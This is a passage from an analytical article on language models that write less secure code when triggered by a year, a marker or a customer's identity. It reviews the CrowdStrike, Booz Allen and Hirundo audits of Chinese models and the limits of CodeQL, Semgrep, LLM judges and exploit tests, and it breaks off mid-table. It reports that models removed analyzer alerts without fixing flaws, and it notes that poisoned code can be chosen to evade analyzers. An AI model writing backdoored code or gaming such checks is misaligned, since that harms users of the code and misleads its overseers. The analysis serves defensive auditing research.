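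Tan and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence that a trigger's control can spread. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained an odd marker and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. When asked general questions, the model then gave misaligned answers if the marker was present and aligned answers if it was absent. Every training example was a coding task, so the marker's effect spread further than it would in going from SQL injection to path traversal. But the researchers scored misalignment rather than the security of new code. A model may also learn to treat a meaningless marker as a switch more easily than a year, which appears in ordinary text for many other reasons.

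The rest of the prompt can also act as a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior, after which the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. A system prompt that resembled the coding data acted as an unintended trigger, making such answers ten times as frequent, though still rare at 0.41%. If year-triggered models pick up similar associations, the year may work less well as a trigger when the task doesn't resemble the training data, even if the model can write a flaw that fits the task.

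## Audits of released models whose code security changes with the prompt

Developers can download many models without knowing what went into their training, and any of them could in principle contain a backdoor. An auditor can look for one by adding a detail to the prompt that should not affect the code, usually who the customer is, and checking whether the code becomes less secure. Three companies have audited Chinese models this way. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, and Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by the AI company Hirundo.

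All three companies found less secure code for some customers whom the Chinese government might see as opponents. Each ran its own study and has a commercial interest in the subject.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail varied | 121 combinations of organization and place | 27 phrases, plus five longer descriptions of the user | Customer: neutral, US defense contractor, Chinese defense contractor, Hong Kong democracy group |
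| Tasks | 50, in ten security categories | Eight: seven in Python, one in PHP | One web service |
| Answers | 30,250 per model | 3,389 runs, of which 1,016 got a vulnerability score | 190 apps per named customer, 380 neutral |
| Scorer | LLM judge | Several methods, combined in a score | Exploit tests |
| Main result | 19% vulnerable without a trigger phrase, 27.2% for a control system in Tibet | Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score 130% higher for a US federal agency | 70% of apps hackable for the US contractor, 59% for the Chinese one |
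| Business interest | Sells security products | Government contractor that evaluates AI models | Sells modifications to models |

### How 11 points become "19% more likely"

Hirundo asked for the same app every time, a service where users sign up, log in and store a secret. It changed only the phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for. The task comes from BaxBench, a benchmark that runs each app and attacks it with prepared exploits. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

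The underlying rates appear in a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Luria calls the US contractor's apps 19% more likely to be hackable, which is the relative increase:

- difference: 70% − 59% = 11 percentage points
- relative increase: 11 ÷ 59 ≈ 19%

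Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't show the high starting rate. The same gap could also be described as "27% fewer apps that withstood the attacks", because that share fell from 41% to 30%. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that anyone using the code needs other safeguards, because more than half the apps fail even in the better case.

With 190 apps per customer, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 points. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly certain, but its true size could be anywhere from negligible to twice the headline figure.

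Most of the security failures occurred because the app checked that a user had logged in, but not that the secret they requested was their own. Almost 47% of the Hong Kong group's apps leaked secrets this way, compared with about 37% of the neutral apps, for which Hirundo named either no customer or a local football fan site. In a further test, Hirundo told the model to follow security best practices, and attacks succeeded against 74% of the US contractor's apps and 59% of the neutral ones.

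An exploit test is a strong way to score this kind of flaw, but apps that failed to start could have skewed Hirundo's results. BaxBench's own leaderboard scores only apps that pass a full functional check. Hirundo tested every app that ran, because apps written by a model this small rarely pass that check. If its totals also include apps that failed to start, a customer whose apps start more often would look less secure, even if the model's code was equally secure for everyone.

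### Hirundo's remedy

Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and published the result as a "Westernized" Qwen3-Coder. By the company's account, this retraining used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions. Antipov gives the rates before and after:

| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US contractor, Chinese contractor | 70%, 59% | 56%, 55% |
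| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong group, neutral | 47%, 37% | 26%, 30% |
| Hackable, with security instruction: US contractor, neutral | 74%, 59% | 49%, 48% |

Luria writes that all three gaps disappeared. But a clear gap in one model and no clear gap in another doesn't establish that the models differ. In the first row, the gap shrank by 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 24. The third row has only 70 apps for the contractor and is just as uncertain. Only the Hong Kong gap changed by clearly more than chance would easily produce.

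Luria also presents the experiment as proof that the vulnerability lies in the weights. There was already little doubt of this, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt. The weights determine how a model run this way responds, whether its developer planted the response or it arose by accident.

Uren advises caution because the research favors Hirundo's business interests. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team. Antipov had written three days earlier that an independent check cast doubt on the original conclusions.

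### The Tibet result and an attempt to repeat it

CrowdStrike also used short phrases, adding an organization, a place or both, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", to the basic system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". The researchers sent each combination of phrase and task to the model five times. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In a check of 85 answers, the judge agreed with a human annotator on whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

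The rise from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet is 8.2 points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Although this rise is smaller in points than Hirundo's, it is more than twice as large in relative terms because DeepSeek-R1 started from a much lower rate.

In CrowdStrike's most vivid example, DeepSeek-R1 built a web app for a Uyghur community with a sign-up form and an admin panel but no working authentication, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, while a football fan site had milder ones. But the Uyghur prompt combined several politically sensitive details in a more complex task, so it can't show which of them mattered.

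In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes how two researchers in MATS, a training program in AI safety, tried and failed to repeat CrowdStrike's main result. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. A judge scored the answers on the same five-point scale, and then with a yes-or-no question written for each task. The researchers also ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that scores code with static analysis. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference.

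This failure is weaker evidence than it might seem. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The researchers' judge also rated about 85% of the answers vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test, so there was little room for an increase. If the trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by as much as in CrowdStrike's test, the rate would rise from 85% to only about 90%.

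The gap between 19% and 85% for the same model is more troubling than the missing effect. A commenter who read some of the untriggered answers also found the code very insecure, so false alarms by the judge probably don't explain the whole gap. The replication's tasks may have been harder to do safely, or its cut-off may have been stricter, since it counted a rating of 3 or more as vulnerable, whereas CrowdStrike describes its figures as rates of severe vulnerabilities. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a background in security.

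### Booz Allen's 130%

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested five models with one-line prompts that used CrowdStrike's sentence template. Its main report mentions more than 2,800 trials, and Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives the full count as 3,389. The models refused so many requests that only 1,016 answers received a vulnerability score. That averages fewer than eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 phrases, though Booz Allen repeated the most important tests up to 15 times.

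The refusals may also have distorted the comparison. If a model refuses the more sensitive or demanding requests from one customer but accepts them from another, the programs left to compare come from different mixes of tasks.

The 130% increase is in an aggregate vulnerability score, not in the share of vulnerable programs. Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable code 59% of the time for Hirundo's neutral customers when told to be careful, and a 130% increase in that rate would put it above 100%. In both audits, Qwen3-Coder's code got worse for American government or defense customers, but the figures can't be compared directly.

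Among the other Chinese models, the score rose by 20% in one and 5% in another, and Kimi K2.5's did not change. Booz Allen counts both rises in its finding that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, but it publishes no margins of error. Claude's score fell by 18% when the prompt contained the same phrase. If a change of that size can happen by chance, the rises of 5% and 20% mean very little. If Claude's change is real, a model with no pro-Beijing training also writes more or less secure code depending on the customer.

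The longer descriptions of the user differ in more than nationality. The American one mentions classified systems and two US security standards, the Chinese one cites a Chinese standard, and the neutral one contains no security guidance. A difference in results between the American and neutral descriptions could therefore come from the security wording. The single-phrase comparison with a federal agency avoids this problem, but it compares a government customer with no customer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the customer being American.

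Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban the Chinese models, and points to its own investment in tools for evaluating them. But it says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional.

### Backdoor, side effect, context or chance

Luria describes the earlier audits as early evidence of backdoors and likens such models to sleeper agents, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. The small gaps don't show whether a backdoor was planted, because a weak planted backdoor and an accident could produce the same figures. The year-triggered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a trigger gap of only 8.0 points, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 8.2 for the Tibetan control system.

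CrowdStrike prefers to explain its result as a form of emergent misalignment that spreads from political training to code, rather than from code to conversation. Training a model to follow the party line might lead it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might then worsen its code. DeepSeek-R1 does treat some of these groups differently. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

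CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This suggests that the bias can pass from one model to another through such training, although CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model's code.

Hirundo's retraining is the most direct evidence for a political side effect. It cut the share of censored or slanted answers on sensitive topics from 46.6% to 4%, and the security gaps also shrank, although the retraining included no code. But further training of any kind might weaken a fragile response to the customer's name. Giving a copy of Qwen3-Coder the same amount of retraining on unrelated material would show whether removing the political content caused the gaps to shrink. Kimi K2.5 is a partial counterexample. It refused politically sensitive work much as the other Chinese models did, but its security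 score stayed flat when the customer was the US government.

The security of ordinary models' code also varies with the surrounding code, even when the prompt has no political content. In a November 2026 study, Sun and colleagues gave coding agents identical tasks in code bases that differed only in the security of existing code. They tested one Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When agents wrote a new web backend, insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average compared with having no neighbors. When agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, the average gap between having safe and unsafe similar code elsewhere in the project was 35.4 percentage points.

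The agents seem to have been copying existing code, often knowingly. When asked to explain a vulnerable choice, they attributed it to another place in the code 76.5% of the time, and when asked to review their work, they recognized the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Warning them to be careful with existing code reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

So a gap in code security between two prompts is not in itself a sign of a backdoor. But Sun and colleagues varied code that the agent could imitate, whereas a customer's name gives it nothing to copy. When the neighboring code had flaws of a type that could not occur in the new task, its effect was small. This is evidence against the idea that any hint of low quality makes an agent careless, so the study supports the context explanation less strongly than it appears to from its headline figures.

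A customer's name could still affect code security through associations from pretraining. Public code for small advocacy groups may differ from public code for large companies, and a model might imitate those differences. This could explain Hirundo's Hong Kong result, because an advocacy group differs from a football fan site, or from no customer, in more than its politics. A democracy group in another country would be a better control. The two defense contractors are well matched, so the 11-point gap is harder to explain this way. CrowdStrike also tested two Western models but published their vulnerability rates only for prompts without trigger phrases, so its figures don't show whether mentioning Tibet has the same effect on them.

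When researchers compare many phrases and report the most striking result, that result could well be due to chance. CrowdStrike's 121 combinations allow 120 comparisons with the plain prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, about six would appear significant even if no phrase had any effect, and about three of those would point toward less secure code. With 250 answers per phrase, the largest rise produced by chance among the 120 comparisons would typically be around 6 percentage points, or less if the model nearly always gets some tasks right and others wrong. The rise for Tibet was 8.2 points, which is not far above that.

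CrowdStrike reports significant increases for phrases about Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. This pattern is better evidence than any single rate, because random errors would also produce increases for the car makers and retailers on the list. It would be more convincing alongside the rates for all 121 combinations.

Hirundo's design allows 14 comparisons, counting every pair of customers on both kinds of failure, with and without the security instruction. Each of its three headline gaps has a p-value of about 0.02, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for 14 comparisons. But the three gaps come from separate sets of apps and are all in the same direction. Chance is a poor explanation for all three together if Hirundo chose them before seeing the results, but the evidence is considerably weaker if it chose them afterwards.

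### No held-out set

Researchers who build a year-triggered model know which tests are new to it because they have a list of its training examples. Auditors of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder have no such list. Even if CrowdStrike had found the same increase in vulnerable code in all ten of its security categories, it could not tell from the results whether DeepSeek had trained on vulnerable code in all ten, had trained on it in one category and the behavior had spread to the others, or had used no deliberately vulnerable code.

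Consistency across tasks helps a company decide whether to use a model, because it indicates how much of the company's software the problem might affect, but it isn't evidence of generalization. None of the audits tests consistency very far. Hirundo used a single task. Booz Allen's only PHP task was also its only one about payments, so a different result in PHP could come from either the language or the task.

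The auditor also lacks a copy of the model from before the suspected training. Without it, an audit can measure a trigger gap by changing the customer in the prompt, but it cannot measure the backdoor effect. Hirundo's modified Qwen cannot serve as that copy because it is the product of additional training. An audit cannot show that a model has no backdoor, because it tests only the triggers the auditor thought of. These three audits varied customers and places but not the year, so a year-triggered model would have shown no gap between customers.

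If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, political training has affected how the model writes code, which would be a broader generalization than any researchers have measured in year-triggered models. Researchers could test this by training an open model only on political answers and comparing the code it writes for different customers before and after that training. Every programming task would be new to the training because it would include no code.

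## How accurately static analyzers, judges and exploit tests find vulnerabilities

Every rate of vulnerable code in these experiments and audits depends on which programs a person or tool judges to be vulnerable. Those judgments can differ widely, as they did when the two LLM judges rated DeepSeek-R1's ordinary code.

A few studies that checked the scoring tools against human experts or working attacks found large errors that vary by vulnerability type. This makes it harder to test whether a backdoor carries over to a new type.

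### How CodeQL follows data through a program

The original 2024 experiment used CodeQL for scoring. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, the tool turns a program into a database, runs queries against it and presents the results as alerts. The database holds the program's syntax tree (how each statement is built up from smaller parts), control flow graph (the order in which statements can run) and data flow graph (where each value can travel), so CodeQL can do more than search source code for suspicious text.

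A query for an injection flaw looks for a path from a source, where outsiders can supply data, to a sink, where that data can do harm. This Python web page, adapted from GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, contains such a path:

```python
def show_user(request, username):
    sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(sql)
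        user = cursor.fetchone()

urlpatterns = [url(r'^users/(?P<username>[^/]+)$', show_user)]
```

CodeQL can trace the flaw as follows:

1. The last line connects the function to a web address, so whoever visits the page chooses `username`. The query marks it as a source.
2. The `%` operator inserts `username` into a database command. The result, `sql`, is a new string, but it contains the visitor's text, so the query treats it as tainted too.
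3. `cursor.execute` runs `sql` as a command. The query marks this as a sink.
4. Nothing on the way cleans the text, so CodeQL raises an alert that lists the steps along the path.

The second step needs what GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* calls taint tracking. Plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, whereas taint tracking also follows anything built from it. A query can also define barriers, where tracking stops, such as a function that makes the text harmless.

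If the page used a placeholder instead, the visitor's text would never become part of the command, and there would be no path to report.

### A flaw with no path to follow

Some flaws don't involve dangerous data reaching a dangerous operation. An example is the missing ownership check behind most of the security failures in Hirundo's audit:

```python
@login_required
def show_secret(request, secret_id):
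    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute("SELECT text FROM secrets WHERE id = %s", (secret_id,))
        return JsonResponse({"secret": cursor.fetchone()[0]})
```

Anyone with an account can read other people's secrets by changing the number in the web address. The SQL-injection query correctly finds nothing, because the code passes the number to the database as a separate value. The flaw is a missing condition, such as `AND owner = %s`. To find it, a tool would need the information that each secret belongs to one user, because the same function would be safe on a noticeboard where every member may read every notice.

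GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python* lists no CodeQL query for CWE-639 (authorization bypass through a user-controlled key) or CWE-306 (missing authentication). If researchers held out CWE-639 and scored the Python code with CodeQL's standard queries, they would find no transfer, however many permission checks the model left out.

One CodeQL query for C#, described in GitHub's *Missing function level access control*, searches for sensitive actions, such as deleting content, that lack an authorization check. GitHub rates the query's precision as medium and leaves it out of the default set. In *False positive*, a developer, alensiljak (2024), reported dozens of likely false alarms from this query and a related one, because the project enforced permissions through its own custom attribute. Such a query has to recognize every way programmers might write an authorization check, and each project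 can write its own.

### A false alarm

CodeQL can also report a path that doesn't exist. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs of which about half contain a planted flaw. In shortened form, it reads:

```java
String param = request.getHeader("name");   // the visitor's text
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);
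String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");      // always "a_Value"
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The program stores the visitor's text in the map under one key and reads the other. CodeQL doesn't track which key holds which value, so it treats any value read from the map as tainted and wrongly warns that the command depends on user input. Semgrep makes the same mistake.

Across the whole benchmark, CodeQL flagged 97.0% of the vulnerable programs but also 68.2% of the safe ones. It flagged every safe program in the weak encryption and weak random number categories. The benchmark contains many deliberate traps, so ordinary code should produce fewer false alarms.

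False alarms are common in real projects. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on 79 vulnerable versions of open-source Java projects and got 3,426 alerts. They examined a random sample of 50 and judged 31 to be false. In a second sample of 50 alerts, from five C and C++ projects, 22 were false. These rates are rough because the samples are small and one person labeled nearly all the Java alerts.

### Incomplete programs and uneven coverage

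CodeQL needs to see both where untrusted data enters a program and where it is used, but a language model often answers with a single function, which may not include both. In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a thread on CodeQL's GitHub issue tracker, a user asks why CodeQL found nothing in a function that inserts a contract name into an SQL command and returns the result, although Bandit had flagged it.

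According to the reply, CodeQL does not flag this function in isolation because the text inserted into the command has to come from a user and the finished command has to be executed, and neither happens inside the function. The reply also mentions that CodeQL had no model of Pandas, a popular data-analysis library, so it could have missed the flaw in the complete program as well.

CodeQL may be right about such a fragment, because the function is harmless if the rest of the program only passes in fixed names. A human reviewer or an LLM judge will probably treat the name as user input and label the function vulnerable. Part of the disagreement between scoring methods therefore comes from different assumptions about the unwritten rest of the program.

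Coverage also varies between libraries and languages, and it changes as GitHub adds library models. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 4* describes how to model one library, Gradio. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026), the default set had 497 security queries covering 170 weakness categories, and the extended set added 131 queries and 32 categories. Those totals combine all of CodeQL's supported languages, and a category with a query in C# may have none in Python. Researchers who move a test to another language therefore also change the queries that score it.

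CodeQL can fail to detect a weakness category even when it has a query for that category. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python prompts to seven models and scanned the 567 resulting programs for 12 weakness categories. CodeQL found no instances of six categories. It had no query for three of them, but it did have queries for two others, SQL injection and unsafe deserialization.

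The researchers then asked GPT-4o to look for the six categories, and it reported 51 SQL injections. Nine of the prompts, which produced 63 programs, were designed to elicit that flaw. The study did not measure GPT-4o's accuracy, so some of its reports may be false, but it would be surprising if all 51 were. A likely reason CodeQL reported none is that the programs were short and had no recognizable source or sink.

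Of CodeQL's 559 findings, 381 concerned the exposure of sensitive information, and 69% of those came from Flask web apps running in debug mode, a setting meant for testing. This one setting accounts for nearly half of all the findings. Most of the exposure findings also came from prompts written to elicit other flaws, so a test that counts any alert could end up measuring how often a model leaves debug mode on.

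### 1,080 programs checked by hand

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) report the most direct test of CodeQL on model-written code in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. They surveyed nine studies of model-written code published in leading software engineering venues in 2025 and found that eight had used static analyzers to score it. To check how reliable such scores are, they took 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one weakness category.

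One trained reviewer read all 1,080 programs and decided whether the target flaw was present. A second independently read one program per task, and a faculty expert settled any remaining disagreements. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari report the recall and precision of both tools, from which the approximate numbers of programs follow:

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
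|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Vulnerable programs flagged, of about 421 | 143 | 227 |
| Secure programs flagged, of about 659 | 71 | 210 |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 32% |

CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs, and a third of its alerts were wrong. Semgrep found more of the flaws but raised about three times as many false alarms.

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, close to the true figure of 61%, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about 194 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones.

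Using both tools catches only slightly more vulnerable programs than using the better one alone. The tools flagged 34% and 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 30% were flagged by both, so at least one tool flagged 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%. Neither flagged the other 42%. One program that both tools missed was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. It accepted the address `https://example.com@evil.com`, which a browser reads as the site evil.com with "example.com" as a username.

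The paper contains a discrepancy. It states that 61% of CodeQL's results and 65% of Semgrep's agreed with the human labels, but its own recall and precision figures imply otherwise. A tool agrees with the reviewers when it flags a vulnerable program or leaves a secure one alone:

- CodeQL: (143 + 588) / 1,080 ≈ 68%
- Semgrep: (227 + 449) / 1,080 ≈ 63%

Rounding can't explain the difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. If "agreement" covered only the programs a tool flagged, it would equal precision, but those figures don't match either. The recall and precision figures are more believable, because they reproduce the share of programs that each tool classified as secure (80% for CodeQL and 60% for Semgrep). The stated agreement rates favor Semgrep, but the rates implied by recall and precision favor CodeQL. Agreement is also a poor measure here, because a tool that called every program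 secure would agree with the reviewers 61% of the time.

CodeQL's recall of 34% may not apply directly to year-triggered models. Firouzi and Ghafari used programs that GPT-4o had critiqued and revised, which probably removed many of the obvious flaws. A year-triggered model that pastes user input into a database command writes the kind of flaw that CodeQL was built to find. CodeQL's recall may therefore be higher for the flaws such a model was trained to write than for less typical flaws on new tasks.

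CodeQL's higher recall on the OWASP Benchmark (97.0%) suggests the same, since those programs are complete and belong to well-covered categories.

### High recall that carries little information

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tested Semgrep and Bandit on code that three models wrote for three sets of Python tasks. Each set has its own independent measure of security. SecEvalPlus has security tests for every task, BaxBench attacks the running app, and RiskyPy uses an LLM judge. The study compared the tools' alerts with these measures only on working programs.

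Recall was 4.2% to 5.6% on SecEvalPlus and 80.0% to 93.8% on RiskyPy. The higher recall isn't much of an improvement, as shown by the figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. The false-positive rates can be calculated from the other numbers.

| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs that are insecure | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Recall | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |
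| False-positive rate | 2% | 36% | 86% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |

On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 94% of the insecure programs, but also 86% of the secure ones. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all programs. The analyzers therefore did little better than flagging every program, which would give 100% recall and 45.5% precision.

This is because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. Such tasks tend to call for code that the analyzers flag whether or not the program handles it safely, such as fetching an address that the user supplies. Almost every solution gets an alert, so the alerts can't be used to tell safe solutions from vulnerable ones.

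Errors by RiskyPy's judge may hide part of a real difference. BaxBench avoids such errors by using successful attacks to decide which programs are insecure, but the alerts were no better there. The analyzers flagged 32% of the exploitable apps and 36% of the others. The most common alert warned against accepting connections from any network address, which the apps must do for BaxBench's tests to reach them.

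On SecEvalPlus, by contrast, 215 of 347 working programs failed a security test, and the analyzers flagged only nine of those. Many of the flaws in this set have no recognizable pattern in the code. Some programs may also have failed because the tests are strict, for example by rejecting a malicious input in a different way than the test expects.

Lunghi and colleagues left out CodeQL because they needed an analyzer fast enough to run after every line of code. They acknowledge that its deeper data-flow analysis could change the results.

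### When the score improves but the code doesn't

Lunghi and colleagues mainly tested whether models write safer code when they receive an analyzer's alerts. They compared four ways of passing on the alerts, some while the model writes code and some afterwards. They did this with three models, for a total of 12 comparisons on RiskyPy.

In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and had no analyzer alerts rose significantly, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure according to the independent LLM judge rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. RiskyPy has just 73 tasks, so the test could have missed small improvements. But this share fell in seven of the 12 comparisons, so the small number of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

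A model can remove an alert without fixing the flaw, for instance by rewriting the line in a form the analyzer doesn't recognize or by breaking the program. In one comparison, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but more than half of all its programs then had no alerts and didn't work.

Analyzers are thus unreliable for assessing code that someone has already selected or rewritten to pass their checks. An attacker planting a backdoor can choose poisoned code that analyzers don't flag, a risk that Morkonda and colleagues also mention.

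### LLM judges and the experts behind them

An LLM judge can evaluate an incomplete program in any common language and detect a missing permission check. Its accuracy is hard to measure because experts also disagree about which code is vulnerable.

Lunghi and colleagues validated GPT-5.1, the RiskyPy judge, by having two software engineering experts label the same 50 programs as secure or insecure. The experts agreed with each other on 33 programs (66%). The judge agreed with each expert more often, on 74% of the programs for one and 72% for the other.

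That doesn't make the judge more accurate than the experts. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were. One called 30 programs secure and the other only 17. The judge's standard fell between theirs, so it was too lenient if the stricter expert was right and too strict if the other was.

The judge matched the experts on 84.9% of the 33 programs where they agreed with each other. This is the best available estimate of its accuracy, but these were the clearer cases, and with so few programs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 93%. On the 17 programs where the experts disagreed, the judge sided with one expert nine times and the other eight.

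How much experts agree seems to depend heavily on the question they are asked. Lunghi and colleagues asked whether a program had any vulnerability exploitable in the context of its task, and their experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.361, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Firouzi and Ghafari asked about one named flaw in each program and report a kappa of 0.94, but don't make clear whether they calculated it before the reviewers discussed their disagreements. The programs also differed, but a narrow question is probably easier to answer consistently. A narrow question suits a test of a particular weakness category, as long as nobody takes a "secure" verdict to mean that the program has no other flaws.

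Judges can struggle even when the code contains all the necessary evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave deepseek-chat 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The model judged both versions correctly in ten pairs, compared with the seven or eight expected from random guessing. The test is hard because the two versions often differ by only a line or two. Liu and Gao found that the model's statements about the code were almost always correct, and that its mistakes came from overlooking things or drawing the wrong conclusion.

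The main experiment added notes from a static analyzer, some of them deliberately false, and covered 11 model configurations. False assurances that a safety check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Showing an LLM judge an analyzer's reassurances is therefore risky, although a report with no alerts is less persuasive than a specific false claim that a check exists.

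Comments in the code might mislead a judge in a similar way, and models often write comments alongside their code. Liu and Gao cite one earlier experiment in which made-up safety claims in comments led LLM detectors to miss more vulnerable code, and another, with 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. Researchers can rule out this effect by removing comments before the judge reads the code.

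Another option is to have a language model review an analyzer's alerts and dismiss the false ones. Xiong and Zhang tried this on the Java alerts they had labeled. In its best setup, GPT-5 worked as an agent that could search the whole project, and it dismissed 93.3% of the false alarms but also two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek Chat in the same setup dismissed none of the real vulnerabilities, but only 38.7% of the false alarms. This kind of review can't find vulnerabilities in programs the analyzer failed to flag, because the model never receives those programs.

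### Exploit tests

BaxBench, which supplied the task for Hirundo's audit, runs both functional tests and attacks on each app. A successful attack demonstrates the flaw directly, so false alarms should be rare. CWEval, a benchmark of smaller programming tasks, also runs functional and security tests on each program.

Exploit tests have an advantage over static analyzers such as CodeQL for measuring transfer between languages. BaxBench attacks apps over the network, so the same attack can work on a Python app and a Go app with the same functionality. CodeQL uses separate queries for each language, with different gaps in what they detect.

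But broken programs can look secure here too. One of the methods that Lunghi and colleagues tested on BaxBench inserted Semgrep's alerts into the prompt while the model was writing. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the results were:

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Apps successfully attacked | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Apps that work | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Apps that work and withstood every attack | 38.9% | 28.6% |

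Many of the apps became unreachable after the alerts, so the first row doesn't show that the alerts made them safer. Semgrep flagged the network setting that BaxBench requires, and the three models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. With another method, no attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's apps, but none of the apps worked. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the researchers also report how many programs work.

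Some weaknesses are also hard to detect by sending requests to an app. An app that stores passwords with an outdated hash function may respond exactly as a secure one would, so the test has to inspect the stored data.

Flaws that open only for a particular input are even harder to find with exploit tests. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, for example, a hidden branch responded to the word "export". A tester who didn't know to send that word could attack the program many times and find nothing wrong, but the source code given to an LLM judge would include the branch.

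## How scoring errors distort a claim of generalization

Researchers who know how often a tool misses flaws and how often it raises false alarms can calculate how much these errors shrink or enlarge a trigger gap. The distortion differs between weakness categories, so the same backdoor can look strong on SQL injection and weak on missing permission checks just because the tool finds SQL injection more easily.

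### From true rates to flagged rates

Suppose a year-triggered model writes 100 programs under its trigger year and 90 of them are vulnerable. On the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari checked by hand, CodeQL had a recall of 34% and a false-positive rate of about 10.7%. At those rates, it would flag about 31 of the 90 vulnerable programs and about one of the ten secure ones, for a total of about 32.

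The general formula uses p for the true share of vulnerable programs, R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and q for the share that the tool flags:

q = R·p + F·(1 − p) = F + (R − F)·p

Now compare the rates with the trigger (p₁ and q₁) and without it (p₀ and q₀). If R and F are the same in both conditions, the lone F cancels:

q₁ − q₀ = (R − F)·(p₁ − p₀)

The measured trigger gap is the true gap multiplied by R − F. For a model whose true rates are 90% with the trigger and 10% without it, CodeQL would give:

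- with the trigger: 0.34 × 0.90 + 0.107 × 0.10 = 31.7%
- without the trigger: 0.34 × 0.10 + 0.107 × 0.90 = 13.0%

Scoring errors make the true gap of 80 points look like 18.6 points and a ninefold increase look like a 2.4-fold one. The table repeats the calculation with other published error rates. The last three rows use Lunghi and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Tool and test programs | R | F | Flagged with trigger | Flagged without | Measured gap |
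|---|---|---|---|---|---|
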